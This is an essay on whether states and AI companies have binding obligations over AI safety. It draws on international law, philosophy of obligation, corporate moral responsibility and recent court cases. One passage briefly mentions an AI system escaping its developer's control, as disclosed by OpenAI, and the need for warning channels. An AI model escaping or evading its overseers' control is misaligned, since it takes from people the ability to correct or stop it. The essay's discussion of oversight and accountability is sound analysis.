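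The United States and China have a real common interest in preventing a man-made pandemic or an AI that nobody can control. They also both want to be ahead, which only one of them can be. Kant mocked this sort of harmony, in which two rivals want the same thing but only one can have it, with a story about King Francis I of France, who supposedly declared that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. So far neither country has accepted a limit on AI that would put its position at risk.

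### Countries without frontier developers

Governments without frontier developers worry that a rule against dangerous models could leave the most useful ones in the hands of the few countries that already have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an uncomfortable precedent. It recognised five nuclear powers and asked every other country to give up the bomb in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and the five powers still have their weapons.

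A memo presented by Uppsala University (2026) describes two bad options for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign AI systems and depend on states that might restrict the service or withhold the best versions, or they can limit their use of AI and risk falling irreversibly behind. The American ban in June showed how quickly access can disappear. Safety was a reason for the ban, and foreigners lost access because of their nationality.

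The Call answers this objection by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and by asking governments to make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa signed, so the objection has not kept every poorer country away. But the concrete part of the answer concerns the ability to study and test AI, and includes no promise of chips or models. A health ministry in Nairobi that could evaluate a medical model but not obtain it could not use it to treat patients.

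This matters for the duty as well as for the diplomacy, because fair play binds people only to just schemes. A government that was protected from disaster but left permanently dependent could fairly say that it owed the scheme less than full obedience. That would not excuse recklessness towards other countries, since the duty not to endanger strangers has a separate basis. Not every safety rule restricts access. A requirement to test models before release, for example, falls on developers and leaves users in Kenya and California in the same position.

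The Uppsala memo recommends that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together. This would make them more independent but also add another developer. A sixth developer with a 1 per cent yearly risk would raise the total in the earlier example from 4.9 to 5.9 per cent. Ending their dependence on two governments might justify the added risk, but people in countries outside the partnership would bear that risk too.

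### What would show that the overlap is real

Governments that truly feared a common disaster would let outsiders check on them. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors kept watch at the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both governments disliked this but accepted it because they wanted the treaty to hold. Comparable evidence that governments fear a common danger from AI would be Chinese experts checking an American data centre and American experts checking a Chinese one. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected from the new dialogue would be useful, but each side would still have to trust what the other chose to describe.

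The incident channel will be a good test once one government has something embarrassing to report. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Other countries may have no way to detect an AI system that escapes its developer's control, so they would depend even more on a prompt and honest warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Using the channel to tell Beijing about an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July, before journalists found out, would be more valuable than another joint statement from Washington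 and Beijing.

To convince a rival that it fears a common danger, a country must show restraint that puts its own competitive position at risk. The ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models and the limits on chip exports both cost American companies sales, but they protected the American lead. If an American model failed a safety test and Washington held it back for a month while a Chinese rival caught up, Beijing would have some reason to believe that the Americans feared a disaster more than they feared coming second.

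## The view that these grounds create no real obligation

Two groups deny that sociability, consent, reciprocity or shared interests can oblige anyone. Realists about international law think governments follow its rules when it suits them, and that calling the rules binding adds nothing. Some religious thinkers believe that obligations are real but that only God could impose them. If either group is right, a developer that skips a safety test may be imprudent or even wicked, but nobody can show on secular grounds that it had a duty to run the test.

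### Law as a by-product of interest

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner tried to explain states' behavior without assuming that states want to obey the law. They treated each state as a single agent pursuing its interests, given its beliefs about other states' interests and power. States that appear to obey a rule may be doing what they would have done anyway, or coordinating, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. They may also hold back because they expect to deal with each other again, or a strong state may force a weak one to comply.

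In 1900 the US Supreme Court ruled that custom protected an enemy's coastal fishing boats from capture in war. Goldsmith and Posner reviewed the practice and argued that navies had mostly spared boats that were not worth seizing, and had taken them when there was a military reason to, so the rule did not explain the navies' behaviour even though the behaviour fitted it.

Goldsmith and Posner think international law is real and can help states that already want to cooperate, because a treaty can define what counts as cooperation for each side. They are more doubtful about agreements among many states. They are not puzzled that governments like non-binding declarations, since these can also coordinate conduct. In their view, states choose formal treaties partly because ratification shows how much domestic support an agreement has, and partly because a treaty signals that the states are serious.

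They also claimed that states have no moral obligation to follow international law when doing so is against their interests. They argued that a liberal democracy is designed to serve its citizens, so its supporters cannot consistently require its government to put the welfare of the world first. A developer's directors could say something similar about their shareholders. But people cannot authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. If shareholders may not endanger Indonesian patients to save $10 million, they cannot permit their directors to do it, and the same goes for citizens and governments.

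The theory of behaviour is stronger than the moral claim, but it cannot prove it. Goldsmith and Posner left any preference for obeying the law out of their theory as a matter of method, and said that whether leaders have one was an empirical question they did not try to settle. Even if a bank could predict very accurately from income alone which customers will repay their loans, that would not show that the customers owe the bank nothing.

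Andrew Guzman accepted their assumptions but disputed their conclusion. In *The Promise of International Law*, he argued that even a purely rational state has reason to value a reputation for keeping its legal obligations, because other states will then trust its promises. This gives law some influence on behaviour, but only where others can find out about a breach.

### Whether treaties change what states do

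The broadest test of these claims appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the result of a ten-year project led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law. According to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. The team converted the results to a common scale, so that effects on trade could be compared with effects on child labour, and pooled the 82 better studies.

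Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, whereas the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

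Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team had planned its comparisons of policy areas and enforcement mechanisms in advance, in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. On this evidence, an AI treaty that let members shut unsafe models out of their markets would have better prospects than one that relied on publishing information, which would probably achieve little.

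The timing of the effects supports the realists only in part. Treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and no measurable effect when they came into force and became law. But Poirier and Hoffman think the early effects may come from socialisation, as negotiators and governments absorb new expectations of each other, and this is hard to reduce to coercion or self-interest. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, which would produce the same pattern.

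The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance with treaties may be high because many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. This was an answer to defenders of international law, who often point out that compliance is common. Suppose fifty countries join a treaty against a pesticide and all fifty stop using it. If they had already planned to stop, they all complied, but the treaty didn't change what they did.

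The same difficulty makes it hard to prove that a treaty failed, because nobody can observe what its members would have done without it. Every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are almost no non-members to compare with. A treaty may also change opinion in countries that stay out of it, so comparing members with non-members could understate its effect. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* notes that many anti-smoking measures work, but that their success does not show whether countries needed a treaty to adopt them.

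Creamer and Simmons describe narrower, more encouraging evidence that human rights improve when states report to the bodies that monitor treaties. They trace this to four mechanisms: officials absorb new standards, governments learn how to meet them, local groups use the reports to campaign, and the law develops. *Theory and Evidence Regarding the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* adds that results vary with a country's political and legal institutions. A reporting duty for AI developers might therefore work better in a country where journalists and courts can use the reports.

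Hoffman's results should worry anyone who expects an AI treaty to work without penalties, though they measure conduct, not obligation.

### Sanctions and obligation

Hart, who denied that obligation depends on the threat of punishment, also explained why organised punishment is rarer between states than within them. People within a country are roughly equal in strength, so most can safely join together to punish a few offenders. States differ greatly in strength, and punishing one can start a war. A sensible international order may therefore have fewer organised sanctions without having fewer obligations.

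Raponi, in *The Role of Coercion in International and Domestic Law*, takes the same view of coercion, and adds that it is less effective and more problematic between states than within one. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that outside sanctions can weaken the parties' own willingness to cooperate, and explore whether the same could happen between states. This is in tension with Hoffman's findings, though penalties may help some kinds of agreement and hurt others.

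A realist can reply to Hart that governments criticise breaches in the language of duty because doing so is useful to them. That is no doubt often true, but accusing a rival of breaking its word is useful only if some of the audience thinks that promises bind. Hart's account still leaves open whether anyone has a moral reason to respect a legal obligation, and the religious critics focus their attack on that question.

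### Anscombe and the missing lawgiver

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) proposed that philosophers give up the ideas of moral obligation and moral duty if they could. She was a Catholic, and thought these ideas had once made sense. Aristotle had words for unjust and disgraceful acts but no general word for what is morally forbidden. Christianity took its ethics from the Torah and so treated living well as something a divine law required. Later philosophers stopped believing in the law but went on saying "ought" in the same solemn tone. Anscombe compared this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still calls people "criminal".

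Elizabeth Anscombe considered several replacements for God as the source of moral law and rejected them all. She argued that the norms of a society can be vile, and that people cannot legislate for themselves because legislation needs a legislator with superior power. Nature might teach people to eat the weaker. Using a common language might commit people to a sort of contract, but she suspected that it would yield little more than the rule that people must accept the standards they apply to others. That rule is uncomfortably close to the argument that a developer which condemns the theft of its own model must grant strangers similar rights.

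Lowder (2025), in *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, defends secular obligation against her. On his reading, she assumes that a moral law must consist of unconditional requirements that an authority issues and backs with the risk of sanctions. Her idea of law is then much like John Austin's, with God as the sovereign. If Hart was right that legal obligation doesn't need sanctions, it is unclear why moral obligation should. Lowder also notes that nature contains mothers caring for their young as well as predators eating the weak. This answers her charge that nature is cruel, but it also means that we can't derive clear instructions from nature.

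Darwall offers a replacement that was not on Anscombe's list. Someone whose foot is being stepped on can point out that it hurts, or can demand that the other person get off. The demand claims an authority that one person has over another as an equal, and it makes sense without a judge above them both. Anscombe would object that a law needs someone with superior power. But power does not give a demand its authority, since a mugger has power over his victim and still has no authority to demand money.

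The religious view has its own difficulty, which goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, then it is wrong apart from the command. If instead it is wrong only because God forbids it, then a command to be cruel would make cruelty a duty. The American philosopher Robert Adams replied that only the commands of a loving God create obligations. This rules out a duty to be cruel, but an atheist can also see that cruelty is unloving. The two sides still disagree about what turns a good reason into a duty, which is where Suárez had placed the disagreement.

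Believers who say that people must obey God because he made them seem to assume a duty of gratitude that existed before the command. Anscombe had a shrewder answer. She thought that asking for a moral obligation to obey divine law is like asking a court for a further verdict on whether to accept its verdict, and that anyone who asks this has not understood what a verdict is. Her defence is fair, but Darwall can use it too. Someone who agrees that patients have the authority to demand not to be endangered, and then asks why anyone ought to respect the demand, has not understood what that authority is. Both sides rely on an authority that they cannot derive from anything more basic.

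Anscombe's argument would also excuse less than a reckless developer might hope. She thought that without the concept of moral obligation, an act could be unjust and a person could still owe something. A customer who orders potatoes and receives them with a bill owes the grocer money in normal circumstances, and the debt does not depend on a divine law. By the same reasoning, a developer that promises a hospital to delete its patients' records and then keeps them has acted dishonestly. Anscombe would only deny that calling this "morally wrong", with special emphasis, adds anything for a person who does not believe in a divine law.

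### Pope Leo's encyclical

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, or encyclical, on AI. Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God made every person in his own image. This is a claim of revelation, and nobody can accept it as a ground without believing something about God.

Most of what Pope Leo asks for does not depend on belief in God. He wants public oversight of data and technology, so that they serve "the dignity of every person and the common good of all people". He calls for transparent supply chains, ethical due diligence and cooperation among digital platforms to prevent new forms of slavery. He wants the strictest ethical limits on AI in warfare, and he defends multilateral diplomacy against the idea that might makes right. A government with no religion could adopt all of these proposals. Leo addresses all Christians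 and stresses the value of every human being, and Catholic teaching has long held that people can know the main moral duties by reason. It also holds that God is the source of those duties, even for atheists.

David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, observes that the encyclical closely echoes established international law. In *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he traces the encyclical's position on war to the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the laws of war. He also reads the whole letter as an updated case for corporate social responsibility, which would make developers part of its audience. The encyclical's practical demands therefore already have a basis in texts that governments of many faiths, and of none, have accepted.

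The religious foundation does have one advantage in that it directly covers newborn babies and people with severe dementia, who cannot demand anything, keep a bargain or retaliate. It includes them because it holds that every human being bears the image of God. An account that bases duties on those abilities needs an extra step to include them, perhaps by letting others make demands on their behalf.

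### Agreeing without agreeing why

In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from many countries about the basis of human rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain later recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. They said they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought his own justification was the true one, but he did not think others had to accept it before they could act together.

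In 1948 the Brazilian delegation proposed that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights say that human beings are created in the image of God. Peng-chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, replied that China had its own traditions and had not asked to write them into the text. The drafters left out the reference to God and also removed a statement that nature endows people with reason and conscience. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

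This kind of agreement can break down once the parties have to apply it. Two governments may both say that developers must not endanger human life, but one may accept a small risk for the sake of better medicine and the other may not. If they cannot discuss their reasons, they will find it hard to settle the difference.

John Rawls described a firmer kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, in which rivals keep the peace only because neither can currently win. When the balance of power shifts, rivals abandon a *modus vivendi*, but people in an overlapping consensus still have their own reasons to keep to it. The understandings between Washington and Beijing on AI look much more like a *modus vivendi*.

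In an overlapping consensus among AI developers, a Catholic engineer in California and an atheist engineer in Hangzhou could both accept a duty to test a dangerous model. The Catholic could accept it because the people at risk bear God's image, and the atheist because those people are entitled to demand not to be harmed. But agreement does not make a false belief true, and the consensus leaves out anyone whose only commitment is to profit. It does show that people can have the same duty for different reasons, provided that at least one of those reasons is sound.

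### Whether the secular grounds are European

A secular theory is not necessarily neutral. Grotius worked for the Dutch East India Company before he wrote that his rules would hold even without God. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie argued that colonial rule shaped the basic doctrines of international law. In the nineteenth century, European lawyers reserved full membership of the international order for states that they themselves defined as "civilised". Consent has been an equally poor ground for obligation. After the First Opium War, Britain made China sign an 1842 treaty that ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports, and then held China to its terms.

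One reply is that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true, and that similar ideas arose elsewhere. Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they hoped for a reward from the parents. Grotius made much the same point by citing the compassion of small children. But scholars who search long enough can find a parallel for almost anything, and finding one does not give anybody a say in the rules.

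A better answer comes from the people whom foreign powers coerced or ruled. Chinese governments denounced the nineteenth-century treaties as unequal because China had signed them under threat. Colonised peoples demanded independence, arguing that nobody had asked them whether they wanted foreign rulers. Both used the idea of consent to condemn what Europeans had done in its name, which would have made no sense if the idea were good only for excusing Europeans. The critics are still right about who writes the rules. If American and Chinese officials set the limits for AI developers and Indonesia learns of them afterwards, Indonesians may fairly object to how the two governments applied the principles, even if the principles are sound.

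### When nobody is watching

The dispute matters in practice when a developer could gain by secretly breaking a rule. The company in the earlier example could save $10 million by releasing its open-weight model three months early. Suppose only three engineers have seen the test that revealed the danger to Indonesian hospitals. The company estimates a one in two hundred chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost customers. That figure already includes the damage to reputation that Guzman describes. The expected cost of hiding the test is still only $5 million, less than the $10 million saved, so a company that thinks only of its interests will hide it.

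Even if God sees the test result, as a believer might say, a company that delayed only because it feared divine punishment would still be basing its decision on the risk of punishment. Anscombe claimed that a divine law makes the act a violation whether or not anyone is afraid. Darwall can say the same about the patients' demand not to be endangered, because they still have that claim when they don't know about the danger. If that is right, the company has a reason to delay even if the result stays secret. Hoffman's findings still suggest that regulators should not count on the company to act on that reason.

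However, the company's engineers know about the test. If each of them comes to believe that the company owes patients the delay, each might have an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting the test. The chance that at least one reports it would then be about 27 per cent, and the expected cost of hiding it would rise to more than $270 million. Even a regulator who thinks companies respond only to incentives therefore has a reason to care whether their employees believe in obligations.

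## How a company differs from a state as a bearer of obligations

Some early trading companies were hard to tell apart from states. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could raise armies, wage war, make treaties with foreign rulers and impose governors on the people it defeated. Lawyers of the time had to decide whether the law of nations gave such a company rights and duties of its own. No AI developer has an army, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI or DeepSeek can have direct obligations to people abroad, or whether only their governments can.

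### The company that hired Grotius

On 25 February 1603 the Dutch admiral Jacob van Heemskerck captured a Portuguese merchant ship, the Santa Catarina, off Singapore. He was sailing for Amsterdam merchants who had just merged their business into the new Dutch East India Company. Wengrow's *Against the Grotian Tradition* puts the value of the ship's silk, spices and other goods at half the company's capital. The shareholders wanted to keep the money, so the company hired Heemskerck's cousin Grotius, then barely in his twenties, to justify the capture.

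Portugal claimed the sole right to trade in the region because it had discovered the sea route and the Pope had approved its monopoly. Grotius replied that natural law gave everyone the right to sail and trade. He still had to explain how merchants could lawfully wage war, a right jurists usually reserved for rulers. He argued that people had a right to punish wrongs before states existed, and that they keep it wherever no court can hear their case, as on the high seas.

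Imran and Narang, in *Decoding Grotius*, conclude that Grotius recognised companies as subjects of international law, meaning bodies to which that law gives rights or duties directly. Blom and Somos (2020), in *Public-Private Concord through Divided Sovereignty*, are more careful, pointing out that he considered it treason for private groups to go to war without the state's permission, which left little room for private wars. On their reading, he believed that sovereignty could be divided and that some companies could exercise parts of it under certain conditions.

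In principle this gave the company duties as well as rights, since a company that could punish breaches of natural law could also commit them, but nobody held it accountable for its breaches. The Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, were then the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. When the islanders resisted the company, it killed most of them and sold the survivors into slavery. Wengrow adds that by the 1650s the company, which had gone to war for free trade, was enforcing a stricter monopoly than Portugal ever had.

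Many nineteenth-century lawyers reasoned that companies were not subjects of international law, because that law came from agreements between states and companies had no part in making it. The British jurist John Westlake held that the English East India Company could wage war only with powers that the British state had delegated to it, so its conduct was mainly a matter for British constitutional law. An arbitrator reasoned similarly in 1928, when the United States and the Netherlands both claimed the island of Palmas, south of the Philippines. He treated the Dutch East India Company's dealings with local rulers as acts of the Dutch state and awarded the island to the Netherlands.

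Baars (2015), in *From the Dutch East India Company to the Corporate Bill of Rights*, argues that lawyers shaped international law to serve commerce and then developed a "corporation-shaped blind spot". The timing supports this, since chartered companies were colonising Africa in the same decades that lawyers were declaring that only states counted in international law. Wengrow is harsher and thinks the hopes people attach to the Grotian tradition rest on a gross distortion of history.

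This history is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who wants to give companies international rights without matching duties, but a weaker reason to reject the duties. What the company did on Banda was wrong under Grotius's later rule that people must repair the damage they cause through their own fault, and leaving companies out of the law did not help the islanders' descendants.

Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) compares today's technology companies with the English East India Company of about two hundred years ago, which had an army and handled half the world's trade. He thinks the modern companies have less economic and military power but arguably more cultural and political influence. Their lack of an army matters a good deal, though, because a government can send the police to a data centre.

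### Whether a company can owe a moral duty

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must be an agent that faces a choice between better and worse, or right and wrong. It must be able to understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them. It must also have enough control to choose between them.

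The hardest part is showing that a group is an agent at all, rather than a name for several people. List and Pettit rely on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a developer's release committee has three members and a policy of releasing a model only if the tests were thorough and the results were safe. (The committee is invented.)

| | Were the tests thorough? | Were the results safe? | Release the model? |
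|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Chen** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority is not. Most members think the tests were thorough, most think the results were safe, and most oppose the release that the policy says should follow. A committee that has to give consistent reasons for its decisions must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit infer that a group which manages this has judgments of its own, which nobody can read off from its members' judgments one by one. (In this example, a committee that voted on the reasons would release a model that two of its three members wanted to hold back. A careful developer might prefer to be inconsistent.)

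Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, argued in 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. He held that an agent is responsible for an act only if it both intends the act and performs it with its own body, and in a company human beings do both. Critics of corporate responsibility add that punishing a company hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as employees who lose their jobs.

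If only something with a body could have obligations, states would have none either, so someone who thinks that China's signature binds China cannot use this argument to show that DeepSeek owes nothing. A consistent individualist can reject both kinds of duty and say that only officials and managers have obligations, but then it is hard to say who must repair the damage after those people have left. The worry that holding a company responsible hurts innocent people is more serious. Shareholders took the profits and accepted the risk of losing their investment. Employees did not, but citizens who pay for their government's wrongs are in the same position, and few people conclude that states should never pay.

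Holding only individuals responsible can also mean that nobody is. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it. A manslaughter prosecution of the company still failed, because English law then required proof that a senior individual was personally guilty. List and Pettit use the disaster to show that an organisation could divide its work so that no single person is to blame for a terrible result. AI developers divide their work in this way. One team tests a model, a second builds the filters and a third decides on the release, and each trusts that the others have done their part.

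A frontier developer meets the three conditions better than most companies do. It knows that releasing a dangerous model could kill people, it employs specialists to study the danger, and it can delay the release. Nobody fully understands why these models behave as they do, but developers know this, so they are choosing to take the risk when they release one. Similarly, a company controls the decision to publish an open-weight model, even though it loses control of the model once people have downloaded it. On this account, a company can have duties without having everything people usually associate with being a person. List and Pettit don't think groups deserve the same rights as human beings, so a government that closes down a reckless developer does not wrong it as it would wrong a person by killing them.

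### What courts have decided

In September 1948, members of a Zionist militant group murdered Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted compensation, but it was not a state, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could bring a claim. In its 1949 Reparation opinion, the Court said it could, reasoning that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike and that "their nature depends upon the needs of the community".

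A body doesn't have to be a state to have international rights and duties, as the UN shows. But states created the UN by treaty and gave it work that it could not do without such rights, whereas a company comes into existence when somebody registers it under national law. A lawyer could argue that the international community now needs AI developers to have international duties. That would be a reason to give them such duties, but it would not show that they already have any.

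American courts spent decades considering whether companies can be sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate the law of nations. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the plaintiffs alleged that a Jordanian bank had financed terrorist attacks in Israel by moving money through its New York branch. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that nobody could use the statute to sue a foreign company, mainly because such suits cause diplomatic trouble and Congress had not authorised them. Three of the five also thought that international law might treat companies differently from human beings, and noted that international criminal tribunals can try only people.

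Sotomayor (2018) dissented in *Jesner v. Arab Bank, PLC*, joined by three colleagues, and accused the majority of absolving companies of "conscience-shocking behavior". Just Security's *Jesner v. Arab Bank* explains her core argument that international law determines which conduct is forbidden but lets each state decide how to enforce the prohibition. Limits on a criminal tribunal's powers therefore don't give companies permission to finance terrorism. The distinction is a good one, though the article is hardly neutral, since its writer also wrote a brief on which Sotomayor relied.

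Three years later the Court ruled on a suit in which former child slaves from cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire accused Nestlé's American company and the trader Cargill of aiding those farms. The plaintiffs lost eight to one because the events had too little connection with the United States. But five justices indicated, in separate opinions, that American companies have no special immunity under the statute. One of them, the conservative Neil Gorsuch, thought the law's text and history ruled out such immunity (Howe on the Court, *Justices scuttle lawsuit against Nestle, Cargill for allegedly aiding child slavery abroad*, 2021).

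The case most like one against an AI developer is *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, which ended in the U.S. Supreme Court on 23 June 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system to help Chinese officials find believers, whom the officials then tortured. They said Cisco's engineers in California had kept upgrading the system and that the company later added video surveillance, which officials combined with facial recognition. Six justices held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. They left in place three kinds of claim that lawyers already knew in 1789, over piracy, safe conducts and the rights of ambassadors.

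The decision makes it much harder to sue a developer in the United States for helping a foreign government commit abuses. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes such suits as costly to defend, whatever their merits, and says the Court has largely barred them. The majority based its ruling on the powers of courts and Congress. It did not hold that Cisco owed the believers nothing, and it said that the political branches or other international actors might provide redress. No trial tested the allegations, but Sotomayor, dissenting again, wrote that everyone agreed the alleged conduct would violate universally recognised norms.

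Canada's Supreme Court was more willing to let such a case proceed. Eritrean workers said they had been forced to work at a mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Vancouver company. In 2020, the Court refused by five votes to four to dismiss their claims under customary international law, because it was not obvious that companies were exempt from it. Nevsun settled later that year, so the question of whether companies are exempt remains undecided in Canadian law.

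Urbaser, a Spanish company with a stake in a water business in Buenos Aires, brought a claim against Argentina under an investment treaty. Argentina replied that the business had failed to invest as promised and had violated people's human right to water. In their 2016 award, the arbitrators rejected the idea that companies can never have duties under international law. But they found that the duty to provide water belonged to the state, and that Urbaser had taken on its share only through a contract under Argentine law. They suggested, however, that a duty not to violate rights could bind a private party directly.

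That line is very close to the one in Grotius's rules between injuring strangers and failing to help them. Under it, a hospital in Jakarta could demand that an AI developer not endanger its patients, but could not demand that the developer supply it with a medical model.

### Social expectation and an unfinished treaty

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the UN's main standard for companies, give states a *duty* to protect human rights and companies a *responsibility* to respect them. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Ruggie chose the milder word for companies because he did not think international law generally bound them directly. He based their responsibility on what society expects of business, and it applies even where a government fails to enforce its own laws.

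A company that follows the principles looks for ways its business could harm people, acts on what it finds and helps repair harm it has caused or contributed to. It should also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm. On a natural reading, an AI developer should therefore watch for customers who use its chatbot to break into government networks, as one customer did in Mexico.

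Social expectation explains why a company that ignores the principles may lose customers and staff, but it is less convincing as a ground for obligations. In the 1890s many Europeans expected colonial companies to take other people's land, and their expectation did not make it right. Expectations also conflict. Users in California may expect a new model every few months, while patients in Jakarta expect nobody to put their hospital at risk. If the patients' expectation should win, the reason must be that they are entitled to what they expect. The obligation would then rest on that entitlement, which would have to come from something like sociability, or from promises on which the patients relied.

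A treaty could turn what is now only expected of companies into law. The Human Rights Council began work on one in 2014, and 63 states took part in the October 2025 session, according to CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026) reported that the chair then hoped to finish within two years. In May 2026, however, delegates from more than 35 states spent their consultations on the preamble and the first article. ESCR-Net, a network of campaigners, complained that contributions from Saudi Arabia, Japan, Britain and Russia were unhelpful, and reported that the chair would prepare a revised draft in 2027.

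The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* gives 12 to 16 October 2026 as the dates of the next negotiating session. Campaigners announced the session in a Friends of the Earth International press release, *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*. The title seems optimistic, since the talks have lasted twelve years. Recent drafts have placed most duties on states, which would have to pass laws for their companies, so a finished treaty would probably bind a developer through its government's laws.

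### Treaties and orders from above

A company cannot make a treaty, even with a state. In 1933 Iran granted an oil concession to a British company after the League of Nations helped settle a dispute between the British and Iranian governments. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice ruled that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, which gave Britain no rights against Iran.

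Agreements between governments and AI developers are often weaker still. Britain signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 that covers, among other things, sharing technical information about security risks, but it creates no legal obligations. A developer could sign a binding contract instead, but the contract would depend on some country's law, which that country's legislature could change.

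A developer is also subject to a government's orders. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, using export controls to force the company to withdraw them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If Anthropic had promised one of those models to a hospital in Jakarta, keeping the promise would have been illegal for nearly three weeks. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, because it controls that law. A company doesn't control the law it operates under, so it can often argue that keeping its promise became illegal.

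A government's power to order a company to withdraw a model weakens the company's promises to supply it, but barely affects its duty not to endanger strangers, because such an order doesn't require the company to skip a safety test. A foreign hospital that lost access could complain that it had come to depend on the model. Anthropic could partly address that complaint by warning foreign customers in advance that the US government might cut off their access.

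Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests a developer's duties more severely, because the government objected to limits the company had set. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

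The designation made Anthropic's limits expensive to keep but did not force the company to drop them. If a developer has a duty to people not to help surveil them unlawfully, losing a contract does not release it from that duty, though the loss shows how costly the duty can be.

When American judges at Nuremberg tried German industrialists for using forced labour, they had to decide whether fear of the Nazi regime excused the defendants. In the Flick case they accepted this excuse for most of the defendants. They rejected it in the Krupp case because the firm's managers had been eager to get the workers. Fear of a government can excuse the people who run a company only if they had good reason for the fear and did not want to do what the government demanded.

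### Owners and successors

States keep their obligations when their governments fall. In 1923 US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, acting as arbitrator, held that the acts of a former dictator's regime could bind Costa Rica even though Britain had never recognised the regime. A company's debts also survive a change of management, but a company can shrink, move or disappear far more easily than a state can.

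OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. The company's duties to the outside world were the same, but different people now decided what those duties required. A foreign government that had relied on the old board's caution would have had no say in the change.

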